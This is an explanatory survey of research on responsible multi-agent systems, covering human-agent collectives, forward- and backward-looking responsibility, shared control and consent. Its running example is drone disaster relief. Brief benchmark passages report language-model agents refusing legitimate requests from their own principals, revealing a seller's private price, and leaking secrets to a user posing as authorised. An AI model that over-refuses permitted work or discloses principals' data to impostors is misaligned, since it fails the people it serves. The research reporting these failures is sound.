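# Responsible Multi-Agent Systems: Human-Centred Design, Human Control and Understandable Decisions

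## What a responsible multi-agent system is and where the research agenda came from

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect each other and jointly produce outcomes. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal, such as a program that bids for electricity, a delivery drone or a person. The researchers who set this agenda call such a system responsible when people keep control of it, can understand its decisions, and can tell from how it works who must do each task and who must answer for the result. Research on multi-agent systems goes back decades, but the idea that responsibility should be a property of the running system is newer and comes largely from researchers around the University of Southampton in England.

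### Agents, language models and emergent behaviour

Until recently, most multi-agent systems were what Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, call classical. Engineers model the task, and each agent follows rules designed for it. In formation control, for instance, each drone adjusts its position relative to its neighbours until the group holds a shape. Engineers can often prove that the group will settle if they can model its surroundings well. Otherwise, they let the agents learn by trial and error, which makes the system somewhat less stable and its behaviour harder to interpret.

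Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that cannot be seen in any single agent's design. A flock of birds, for example, has a shape that no bird planned. *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships* (Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, 2021) gives a more troubling example from the stock market. After a shock, many trading programs with similar training may all react to the recovery in the same way, causing prices to swing violently. An engineer inspecting any one of those programs might find no fault in it.

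Language-model agents make emergence harder to anticipate. In such an agent, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) plans, acts through tools such as a search engine or a calendar, observes the result and repeats the cycle. Written instructions can even determine the division of labour. Wang and colleagues cite MetaGPT, a system for writing software, whose designers use such instructions to make one agent the product manager and another the programmer. The agents then talk to each other in ordinary language, which has the advantage that people can read the exchange, but no protocol fixes what a message means.

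Many of these systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task into parts and hands them to other agents. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) describes this centralised design alongside teams in which agents work together as equals, and hybrids of the two. When a system with an orchestrator fails, investigators can look for the plan in one place, but the cause may be another agent that misread its part of the task.

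When designers assign no roles, the research question changes from how well a given team performs to what structure will arise from local exchanges, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ashery and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), found that large groups of language-model agents spontaneously developed naming conventions and social biases, and that a minority could shift the prevailing convention. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had agents play a guessing game in which they could not message each other and received only minimal feedback on the group's performance. He measured whether the agents' combined behaviour carried information that the separate agents did not. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them, and changing the instructions could turn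 a collection of agents into a coordinated group. The game was simple, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens in commercial systems, but it shows that even a small change of wording can matter.

Agents that each behave well can still produce a poor joint result. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with agents that acted for different principals (the people or organisations they represent). Even honest and competent agents often failed to reach a satisfactory outcome with current messaging tools.

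### Human-agent collectives and flexible autonomy

Research on responsibility in multi-agent systems began with systems that mix people and software. In *Human-Agent Collectives*, Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014) gave that name to systems in which people and software agents both make decisions and the leader can change during the task. Earlier research had mostly assumed that authority was fixed, with either people using agents as tools or software giving people small jobs and collecting the answers.

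They call the alternative flexible autonomy, in which agents sometimes act alone and sometimes under close human direction. They illustrate it with a rescue operation. A team of drones has instructions to photograph an area and not to disturb the rescue workers until it has finished. One drone then requests help because it has to manoeuvre in a tight space to view a building. As hundreds of volunteers join, the human coordinators leave more of the planning to software. They take some of it back when they see that the software misjudges what people can do, for example by ignoring fatigue.

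Flexible autonomy was the first of four research problems in the 2014 article. The second, agile teaming, is how people and agents can form short-lived teams and disband them. The third, incentive engineering, is the design of rewards that lead self-interested participants to act for the common good. The fourth is an accountable information infrastructure, which lets people check where information came from and who decided what. Jennings (2015) presented a principled science of such collectives as the core aim of the ORCHID research project. The 2014 article also raised the question of who or what would ultimately be responsible for a collective's outcomes, but left it open. Flexible autonomy makes that question harder to answer because who is in charge can change during a single operation.

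### A disaster response, and a lost parcel

*A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) presents a working example called HAC-ER. The researchers designed it with emergency experts and volunteers through workshops, laboratory studies and field trials, and compared its parts with conventional methods.

Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings use this kind of operation to show how decisions depend on one another. Drones photograph the affected area, and people and vision software label the images together. A second group of people identifies the places that need food and works with planning software to assign the deliveries. Other drones then deliver the parcels, while human operators adjust the routes and take direct control where a flight needs finer handling.

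Suppose a parcel lands in floodwater. The drone may have photographed the site before the water rose. The vision software may have proposed the label "open field", and a volunteer with two hundred images to check may have accepted it. The planners chose the field because of the label. The planning software assigned the delivery to the nearest drone, and an operator then changed the route to avoid other traffic, which delayed the drop until the field was under water. Everyone acted sensibly on the information they had. Some steps, such as the labelling, were also shared between a person and a program from the start.

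A failure by any person or machine in this chain could cause a lost parcel or a crash, and Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings conclude that assigning liability is difficult both computationally and legally. If engineers know in advance how the contributors depend on each other, statistical models can identify the unreliable ones. When people and machines jointly label a picture or make a plan, the source of an error may be hard to find unless the system records all the data and decisions.

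The people who set up the team belong in the chain too. In an earlier trial that the three authors report, scheduling software replaced the team leader and let members choose their preferred actions. Their choices could be poor for the team as a whole, because the software did not account for the members' constraints and often could not warn them of the consequences. An arrangement in which a person mediated between the software and the team performed best, ahead of an all-human team. Whoever chooses between such arrangements therefore affects what happens to the parcels, even if they never operate a drone.

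The same paper contains an invented story about a larger operation. David, a relief worker, commands a swarm of 1,000 small drones after an earthquake in an Italian city, while his colleague Tom drives around to verify what the drones report. David sends Tom to check a supermarket in an industrial area. David then sees a warning on his screen of a fire there and a report that the swarm has lost a third of its units in the area. He blames the fire, but Tom radios that all is clear. Tom admits he asked the swarm for scouting support but denies that the crash was his fault. A good record would show whether his request led to the losses, but it would not settle whether he should have foreseen how the swarm would carry the request out, or whether David should have had to approve the flight.

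Sorting out such a case requires two senses of the word "responsible". People have forward-looking responsibility when they are the ones who are to bring about or prevent something in the future. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of friends planning a picnic, where Alice is responsible for the transport and Bob for the food. People have backward-looking responsibility when others attribute to them something that has already happened. After a crash involving driverless cars, for example, investigators look for those who caused it or knew of a way to avoid it.

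Blameworthiness is narrower than backward-looking responsibility, since it also depends on what the agent knew or should have known. A child who plays with a pistol may cause a death without being to blame for it. Tom makes this kind of defence when he denies that the crash was his fault but not that he made the request.

### How the agenda formed

By 2021 two of the authors of the 2014 article had become critical of it. Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings wrote that the framework of human-agent collectives left out the ethical and regulatory problems of reducing people's autonomy or tracking their activity, and did not explicitly consider how to manage failures. They asked instead for partnerships that are "trustworthy by design", in which people and machines can rely on each other, organise themselves around each other's strengths and weaknesses, and answer for their actions. Their agenda had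 six parts:

- systems that keep learning from the people they influence, and so can reinforce those people's biases;
- records that preserve accountability for data and decisions;
- the division of roles between people and machines;
- ways to verify a mixed team, for example by simulating it;
- incentives;
- models of what the participants want.

Some developers chose the simpler solution of leaving a human in control at every step, as when a voice assistant asks for confirmation before it buys anything. The three authors replied that simplifying each machine does not remove the problem, because connecting many machines and people with their own interests produces emergent behaviour that is still hard to predict, control or certify. The trading programs support their argument, though a confirmation step still seems a reasonable safeguard for a single purchase.

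Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) made responsibility the central concept in *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. General statements about how autonomous systems should behave give engineers little they can implement. Responsibility, they argued, is rich enough to carry legal and ethical meaning and precise enough for a computer to reason about. They set out four challenges, two looking forward and two looking back, which the longer 2022 paper developed.

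| What researchers need to develop | Direction | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of responsibility that are practical and provably sound, so that systems tolerate faults | Forward | Only one of three software agents can update a value; if it fails, no other agent can correct the problem |
| Methods for assigning accountability and coordinating tasks in mixed teams | Forward | An autopilot takes over control from a human crew |
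| Tools for dividing a group's responsibility fairly among its members | Backward | Surgeons operate together with partly autonomous robots, and the operation fails |
| Tools for judging blame and accountability in context, as a basis for legal liability | Backward | A driverless car collides, though its owner gave it no direct instructions |

Items in this list can conflict in the disaster response. Sharing a task among several agents makes the system more tolerant of faults, because another agent can step in, but it also gives investigators more agents to consider as the possible cause when something goes wrong.

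Yazdanpanah and colleagues grouped the research into three themes. The first is agents that take their own responsibility into account when they choose an action. The second is reasoning about cases in which obeying one rule breaks another, as when a driverless car with a gravely ill passenger cannot both keep to a safe speed and reach the hospital in time. The third is combining learning from data with logical reasoning, since real agents have imperfect knowledge of their surroundings and the rules in force. Both papers are position papers that define problems and point to promising methods, but neither reports a system that solves them. The overview *From Intelligent Agents to Trustworthy Human-Centred Multiagent Systems* (Soorati, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) places the work in a longer Southampton programme on trustworthy systems, which has had major funding since 2005 and later received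 support from Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub.

All of this work predates the spread of language-model agents. *Position: Towards a Responsible LLM-empowered Multi-Agent Systems* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which Ramchurn co-authored, applied the research programme to them. It argues that older systems ran on predefined protocols, whereas language-model agents are unpredictable and can pass their errors on to each other. For example, two driverless cars told to "slow down due to road conditions" may do so in quite different ways. Its proposals include a human-centred moderator for the whole system. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025), by the same team, extends the argument to the system's entire lifecycle.

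The second challenge in the table remains open. In their review *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe that connecting agents and tools does not establish who is responsible for a subtask, or how the plan should change when a participant cannot meet an obligation. They also distinguish between supervisors, operators, peers and bystanders, because a person's role affects what they can observe and must answer for. A bystander, such as a villager standing where a parcel comes down, has no say in the flight. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a mechanism that makes operational responsibility explicit among the agents and limits their interventions according to role and authority. The paper states that the mechanism does not replace human accountability.

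### Requirements and policies

A design requirement is a checkable property that a system must have, while a policy is a rule for the people and organisations around the system. In the disaster response, a requirement might be that the system shows, for every drone in flight, which operator can stop it, and that the stop command works within two seconds. Engineers can test that on the running system. A matching policy might be that the relief agency keeps a trained operator on duty at all times and reviews every crash within a week. An auditor would check this against staff rotas and meeting notes. The agency could follow this policy fully even if the operator on duty had no means of stopping a drone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes policy guidance for organisations that deploy agents or deal with other people's agents.

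## Human-centred design when many people are involved

Human-centred design starts with the people who use a system or are affected by it, and aims to keep them in control of it, or at least able to oversee its decisions. The stop command for each drone is a requirement of this kind. The machine-centred approach instead builds human values into the agents because, as Ramchurn and colleagues explain, people often cannot intervene or lack the time to understand what a machine is about to do. A passenger cannot give instructions to a driverless car that has half a second to brake for a child, so its designers must decide beforehand how much risk to the passenger is acceptable.

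A system can combine human-centred and machine-centred design. A delivery drone might have a built-in rule against flying over crowds and still obey an operator's command to land. When a system serves or affects several people, its designers also have to decide which people control it if it is human-centred, or whose values to build in if it is machine-centred.

### High automation with high human control

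Engineers have often treated automation and human control as opposites, as in Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of 1978. At level one, the person makes every decision without help. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level ten it acts alone and ignores the person. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this scale wrongly implies that more automation must mean less control. He put the two on separate axes, so that a design can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places.

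Shneiderman does not recommend combining high automation with high human control everywhere. Airbags and pacemakers have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, while people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control system depended on a single sensor, the manual did not describe the system, and the pilots had not been trained to override it. Too much human control is dangerous because it lets a drunk driver start a car that a breath-test lock would have stopped.

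Most of these examples have one user. In a lift, several people share the automation. Each passenger chooses a floor and the software chooses the order of the stops, which nobody minds much because everyone gets to the right floor. A thermostat in a shared office is harder to share. The room has only one temperature, so one worker can gain control over it only if another loses some, however good the software and the control panel are. High automation can give every member of a group a high degree of control if their choices are separable. If not, the group also needs a rule for dividing control, such as a vote or a rota.

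Shneiderman's ideas for road safety raise the same issue. He imagines regional centres, similar to air-traffic control, that supervise thousands of cars and change road speeds with the weather, while drivers need to control less. Human control over traffic might stay high, but it would move from the drivers to the centre's staff. His main claim still holds, because automation need not reduce human control overall. But a single point on his diagram cannot describe such a system, since the driver and the supervisor would be at different points on it.

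Shneiderman also rejects the idea that computers are teammates, partly because he wants human responsibility to be clear. But researchers on human-agent collectives allow software to take the lead, and Ramchurn and colleagues expect that people may sometimes need to take roles subordinate to machines. The scheduling trial described earlier gives Shneiderman's view some support, since the best arrangement had a person mediating between the software and the team.

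### Groups without a shared goal

Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems: Technical & Ethical Challenges of Functioning in a Mixed Group*, point out that many groups of people and computer agents lack the overarching goal that early models of collaboration assumed all team members share. A driverless car and the pedestrians and other drivers it meets are going to different places, but they all have to avoid each other. Gal and Grosz therefore want designers to involve the people an agent may affect as well as those who work with it. For a hospital agent, that means patients and administrative staff as well as doctors and nurses.

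They also warn about applying an algorithm developed for one group of people to another. Researchers have used machine learning to write messages that keep volunteers working on science projects, such as classifying objects in the sky. A ride-sharing company could use the same method on drivers who are about to stop for the day. The harm could be far greater than a galaxy mislabelled by a tired volunteer, because tired drivers may kill people, including those in other cars who had no part in the arrangement.

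Even people who want the same service can have conflicting interests in how it changes. An update may make a learning system more accurate on average but worse for some users, who then trust it less. Martinez and colleagues (2021), whose work Gal and Grosz describe, personalised the updates to each user. This made the system more accurate and more compatible with what users expected. Like the lift, their system could satisfy people separately.

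In *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems*, Stein and Yazdanpanah (2023) tried to extend human-centred design to large systems in which people's preferences have to be reconciled. They use "citizen" to mean an end user or anyone directly affected. Each citizen would have a personal agent that learns their preferences, protects their data and deals with service providers for them. For example, the agent could run the heating when renewable power is cheap and give the energy company only the data needed for that transaction. Third parties would pool anonymous data so that a new agent does not have to learn everything from its owner.

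Stein and Yazdanpanah want multi-agent systems to take account of citizens' needs, act for their benefit, treat them fairly and explain decisions so that citizens can audit and adjust them. Fairness depends on the setting, since people may expect fixed prices for healthcare but accept taxi fares that rise with demand. It also doesn't always mean following the majority. If six residents of a building want it at 23 degrees and four want 19, a majority vote would set it to 23, while a compromise temperature or alternating days would give the four some of what they want. Stein and Yazdanpanah propose finding such solutions with methods from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences.

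The proposal is a research agenda they discussed with participants from 15 organisations rather than a tested system. Its main weakness is that a personal agent acts primarily for its owner. A pedestrian counts as a citizen under their definition but may have no agent to represent them when a fleet of taxis plans its routes. *Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models* (Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah, 2025) proposed using language models to make these systems easier to use and to let citizens give feedback. That could bring in more people, but it does not settle how to weigh their wishes. The *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2026* (2026) still identify a central challenge in trade-offs between stakeholders that no single reward signal can capture.

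### Whose instructions count

A language-model agent often has more than one principal. The constitution Anthropic (2026) uses to train its Claude models lists three kinds: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. Human agents can also have several principals, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that the law already recognises how complicated this is. Agency law also covers third parties, who deal with an agent without being its principal, while computer science, according to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), usually considers only the agent and the person who gives it a goal.

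An agent that helps whoever is talking to it can fail the person it represents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car. The seller asks for $15,000 and tells the agent privately that she would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent reveals it. Li and Shi tested 13 models on such conversations. Nine failed in at most a fifth of the trials. Three failed in more than half, almost always because they refused legitimate requests, such as summarising the seller's own notes for her. Better instructions and extra training reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The scoring covers loyalty and the protection of third parties' secrets, but not whether the buyer gets a fair deal.

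A harder case is an agent that has to serve several people who disagree. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe it as a choice of the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

Here *U* measures how well the action serves each user, and *w* is the weight given to that user's interests. The agent may choose only actions that follow the rules on who takes precedence and who may see what. The formula does not determine what the weights should be. Yang and colleagues set them in advance, so their experiments test whether models follow a given rule, not whether the rule is fair.

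They tested 26 models in three invented office situations:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive tells the agent to halt work on a new model, while an engineer tells it to continue. The agent has to accept the right requests and then carry them out.
- **Access to private data.** The agent guards something like a salary database. It has to answer the director of human resources and refuse an engineer, who may pretend to have permission.
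- **Arranging a meeting.** The agent has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend, and ask those who have not yet said when they are free.

In the first situation, the selection score falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. If three requests are valid and the model accepts two of them plus an invalid one, it scores 67 out of 100. A separate score measures whether the model carries out the accepted requests correctly, for instance by keeping a report under 100 words. For private data, the privacy score measures whether the model keeps secrets from unauthorised users, and the utility score measures whether it helps authorised ones.

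| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Nearly all models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8 and GLM-5.3 from 94.2 to 91.2. Disagreement may not be the whole cause. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues showed four older models the requests from the conflict cases, one top-ranking user's request at a time. Two models improved, one by 11 points. GPT-5.2 stayed about the same and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 7 points, which suggests that for these two the requests themselves were harder in the conflict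 cases.

Privacy tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test would have missed most of its leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but served authorised users poorly. The presence of other people also affected models in different ways. GPT-5.2 seems to have been more cautious with everyone when it was in a group. It leaked nothing there, but revealed secrets in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker. It was also far less helpful to authorised users in a group, scoring 60.3 compared with 99.5 when nobody else was present.

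Meetings were the hardest task, and even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of cases. The four older models scored 15 to 32 points higher when a single organiser spoke for all the participants under the same constraints. Keeping track of several independent people therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty. The exact scores deserve less weight because another language model played the participants, and replacing it with a weaker one lowered the success rates. Newer models may also do better.

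Yang and colleagues also tried giving models a register of users and their authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. This improved one of the four models' results by 7 points and worsened another's by 6. The researchers recommend protecting sensitive data with checks outside the model. For example, ordinary access-control software could withhold the salary database from the engineer regardless of the model's output.

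They add that they ranked people by seniority for convenience in the experiment and do not recommend it as a rule. A chief executive's position gives them no right to an employee's medical records, and a family may have no ranking at all. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, repeats a question from researchers who studied shared voice assistants: what should the assistant do when a woman asks it where her daughter-in-law is? Cila argues that people should know the answer before they agree to use such an agent. Knowing it would help the daughter-in-law if she helped choose the device, but less if the device was already there when she moved in.

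### Incentives and feedback loops

People who rely on a system can have reasons to give it false information. Ramchurn and colleagues report that during a crowdsourced relief effort in Haiti, some participants lied about the number of people in a settlement, or their condition, to influence where help went. They may have been desperate, but a false report could divert food from people in greater need.

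Game theory offers ways to design rules that give people a reason to be honest. Suppose three neighbours want the last free slot at a car charger, which is worth £6 to the first, £4 to the second and £3 to the third. The operator gives it to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, the first neighbour gets the slot for £4. If the second neighbour exaggerates and bids £7, she wins but has to pay £6 for a slot worth £4 to her, so lying leaves her £2 worse off.

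This works in theory, but Ramchurn and colleagues point out that people often settle for the first option that seems good enough and that how options are presented affects what they choose. If the system learns from past behaviour, people may also act strategically now to get better terms later. An auction can also be unfair, because a rich neighbour may outbid a nurse who needs the car for a night shift.

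The companies that run agents have their own incentives. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that users often cannot see an agent's most important choices, such as which options it considers and which provider it picks by default. A travel-booking agent could follow every instruction and still favour hotels that pay its operator a commission, and the user might never learn that a cheaper hotel existed.

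Other problems arise even when nobody intends to cheat. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a security-camera operator who works with a system that learns to identify possible intruders. The operator corrects the system based on their own views, which may include prejudices about age, skin colour or clothing. Because the operator is in charge, the system treats the corrections as true and flags more people of the same kind, which strengthens the operator's prejudice. If the results feed into another system that decides whom the police should watch, the original error becomes harder to find.

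This case is a problem for human-centred design because the operator already has a high degree of control, while the people on camera have none. Giving the operator more would make the loop worse. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest independent reviews, which are expensive, and discussions with the people affected. They also suggest that software may need to counteract users' flawed behaviour, which is closer to the machine-centred approach. Shneiderman's framework allows such limits, since he recommends continuous bias testing and independent oversight. But somebody has to decide when the software may overrule the operator and whose standards it should apply.

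### Consent and people who were never asked

One answer to conflicting interests is to require consent. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, describes an agent that plans to post a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice's permission is not enough, because the picture also affects her friends' privacy. Singh argues that, ideally, everyone an action might harm should consent to it. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act legitimate. For example, taking a bicycle with the owner's consent is borrowing rather than theft.

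Singh adapts three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to judge whether consent is valid:

| Standard | What it requires | How the picture could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The person communicates consent and is free from coercion | A friend does not reply, and the agent takes silence as agreement |
| Subjective | The person is mentally fit, pays attention, intends to consent and has true and complete beliefs | A friend agrees without knowing that strangers can see the picture |
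| Practical | The rules allow the consent, and the person asking neither dominates nor misleads the other | A friend works for Alice and is afraid to refuse |

Common practice falls well short of this. Under the doctrine of "notice and choice", a company tells people what it will do with their information and asks them to agree. Singh notes that people accept because the terms are complicated and they cannot negotiate them. Agents could make matters worse. *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a formal consent model for agents, points out that under a US model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic agent can bind its principal to a contract the principal does not know about. Such a contract might be legally valid but would not meet Singh's subjective standard.

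Withdrawing consent is also difficult. If one of Alice's friends changes their mind, her agent can delete the picture, but another agent may already have passed it on. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents may keep acting as if they still had consent, and that recipients may have stored the data. If agents asked again at every step, people would receive so many requests that they would probably stop reading them.

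Bystanders are the hardest case. A rescue drone that photographs a flooded street cannot ask everyone in view for permission, and if each person had a veto, one refusal could prevent the rescue of the others. The case for photographing the street depends on whether the rescuers need the pictures and protect them afterwards, not on whether people consent by being there. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin used the same reasoning about government. She was objecting to John Locke's argument, which Singh discusses, that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. Pitkin said that consent then means very little, because the government treats those who consent and those who do not in the same way. She thought people should ask instead whether the government deserves obedience.

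Singh's paper sets out a research programme and does not say how an agent should treat people it cannot ask. The law gives third parties some protection that does not depend on their consent. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that a principal cannot keep the profits from an agent's dealings while rejecting liability for the harm the agent causes. But to use that protection, a bystander has to know that an agent was involved and whom to complain to. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Thirty clearly described effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy, and it concerned AI design in general rather than a working agent. One person did most of the classification. Companies may also have procedures that they do not publish, but these would not help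 bystanders who have no way of finding them.

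## What it means for people to stay in control

Human-centred design aims to keep people in control, but "control" can mean very different arrangements. A person may approve each action before an agent takes it, watch the agents and step in when something looks wrong, set limits before the agents start work, or only have the means to stop them. A relief agency could truthfully say that its drones are under human control in any of these cases, but villagers under the flight path would be safer in some than in others.

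### Approving, watching, setting limits and stopping

When a person approves each action, engineers say there is a human in the loop. This gives the person the most control over individual decisions, but it is slow. If each of David's 1,000 drones needed one decision every ten minutes, he would have to make 100 decisions a minute. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) add in *Let Me Take Over* that the person may lack the information or the alternatives to influence the outcome.

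A human on the loop watches the agents and intervenes only when necessary. One supervisor can oversee several assembly robots this way. The supervisor has to know what the robots are doing and what is happening around them, which becomes harder as the number of robots grows. Supervisors who trust the robots too much rarely step in, and those who trust them too little step in too often.

Limits set in advance work even when nobody has time to check an action. An agency might keep its drones 200 metres from a hospital's helicopter pad. But the people who set the limits have to foresee what could go wrong, and Methnani and colleagues note that a designer cannot influence unexpected emergent behaviour in a multi-agent system. They recommend letting the degree of human involvement change with the situation, much like the flexible autonomy of human-agent collectives.

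Stopping a system requires the least knowledge of what it is doing, but it is the crudest form of control. A drone that stops above a crowd still has to land somewhere, and an agency that grounds its whole fleet leaves people without food. An agency would probably want all four kinds of control: limits on every flight, a supervisor, approval for drops near people and a stop command for emergencies.

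### Meaningful human control

The debate over autonomous weapons led to a stricter idea of control. Armed forces commonly required only that an operator be somewhere in the chain of decisions behind an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that this requirement is too loose because the operator often has partial information and little time, and tends to accept what the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person does not guarantee that they are effective, particularly when the system works much faster than they can.

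Campaigners and diplomats therefore called for "meaningful" human control, but without a detailed account of what made control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based such an account on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them from helping a person in the street fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for control from the theory.

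The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic engineering, which focuses on the causal link between the controller and the machine, whereas tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour would change if the controller's reasons did.

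A system can produce good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting snow in the background. A drone might similarly look for landing sites that are flat and evenly coloured. It would do well in dry weather but choose floodwater after a storm, because its operators want dry ground and it responds only to flatness and colour.

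The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. They do not have to be at the controls when something happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is responsible because they decided earlier to drink. Likewise, a pilot who fails to check before a flight whether the collision-avoidance system can be overridden may be responsible for what happens later.

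For a system to be under meaningful human control, the same person has to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but consider its use the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The weapon is not under meaningful human control, because no individual has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

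Meaningful control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack may meet both conditions for such control, and would therefore be easier to blame.

The definition also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a driverless car should follow traffic law, not its driver's personal interpretation of it. In a relief operation, the agency may want to reach as many people as possible, while the residents of a remote village don't want to be reached last. The drones could be under the agency's meaningful control without responding to the villagers at all.

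Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes a further objection, that "reasons" is ambiguous. It could mean what a person wants or the facts that count for or against an action. If it means facts, a flood is a reason for everyone not to drop a parcel in the flooded area, so we cannot use tracking to identify which person is in control. The critic who raised this objection concluded that tracing alone should determine who is responsible. That seems right, but control still requires tracking, because a drone that ignores floods is dangerous even if somebody has accepted responsibility for it.

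### Four properties, applied to the disaster response

Engineers cannot build a system directly from these two conditions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four properties from them that are more practical. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree. They argue that a system completely lacking any one of them is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four does not guarantee such control.

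**The system has explicit moral limits and stays within them.** Car makers already specify the conditions in which a car can drive itself, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system ought to operate. For example, a relief drone may be able to film inside a shelter, but it should not. The agency could also forbid drops at any site that nobody has photographed since the last flood warning, a rule that might have saved the lost parcel. Software can enforce limits on distance or time fairly easily. Other moral limits are vague and disputed, so people have to decide when the system may cross them.

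**People and agents have compatible pictures of the situation.** They need to agree on the task, on who is in charge and on what each of them can do. A driver who thinks the car is steering is in danger if the car's software has left the steering to the driver. In the flood, the volunteer accepted the label "open field" as a description of a photograph, but the planners took it as a description of the ground at that moment. Software also needs a realistic model of people, and the planning software's model left out fatigue. A group of ten people and agents contains 45 pairs, and a misunderstanding may arise in any of them.

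**People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Being able to control something includes having the right tools and enough time. The operator who rerouted the delivery had authority over the route but could not see that the water was rising. The agency should either have shown the operator the water level or let someone who knew it decide about the drop.

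**The agents' actions are linked to people who know that they are responsible.** An investigator should be able to trace the lost parcel back through the change of route, the planners' choice and the volunteer's approval to the photograph. Each person should also know, when they make a decision, that it matters morally. A log can make this tracing possible, but it does little for a volunteer who clicks through two hundred images without realising that drones will drop food according to the labels. A sentence on the volunteer's screen could explain this. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that they ask for more than the original tracing condition, and that the links are harder to establish when many people and technologies contribute to an outcome.

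### Three hard cases

Two relief agencies fly drones over the same valley. Each agency has an operator who understands its fleet, has set sensible limits and can stop every drone in it. Smoke then closes the main route, and both fleets divert to a narrow mountain pass. There, each drone keeps waiting for the others to move, and the batteries run out. Each fleet may have all four properties, but the two fleets together do not. Nobody has set limits for the pass, neither operator can see both fleets, and neither has authority over the other's drones.

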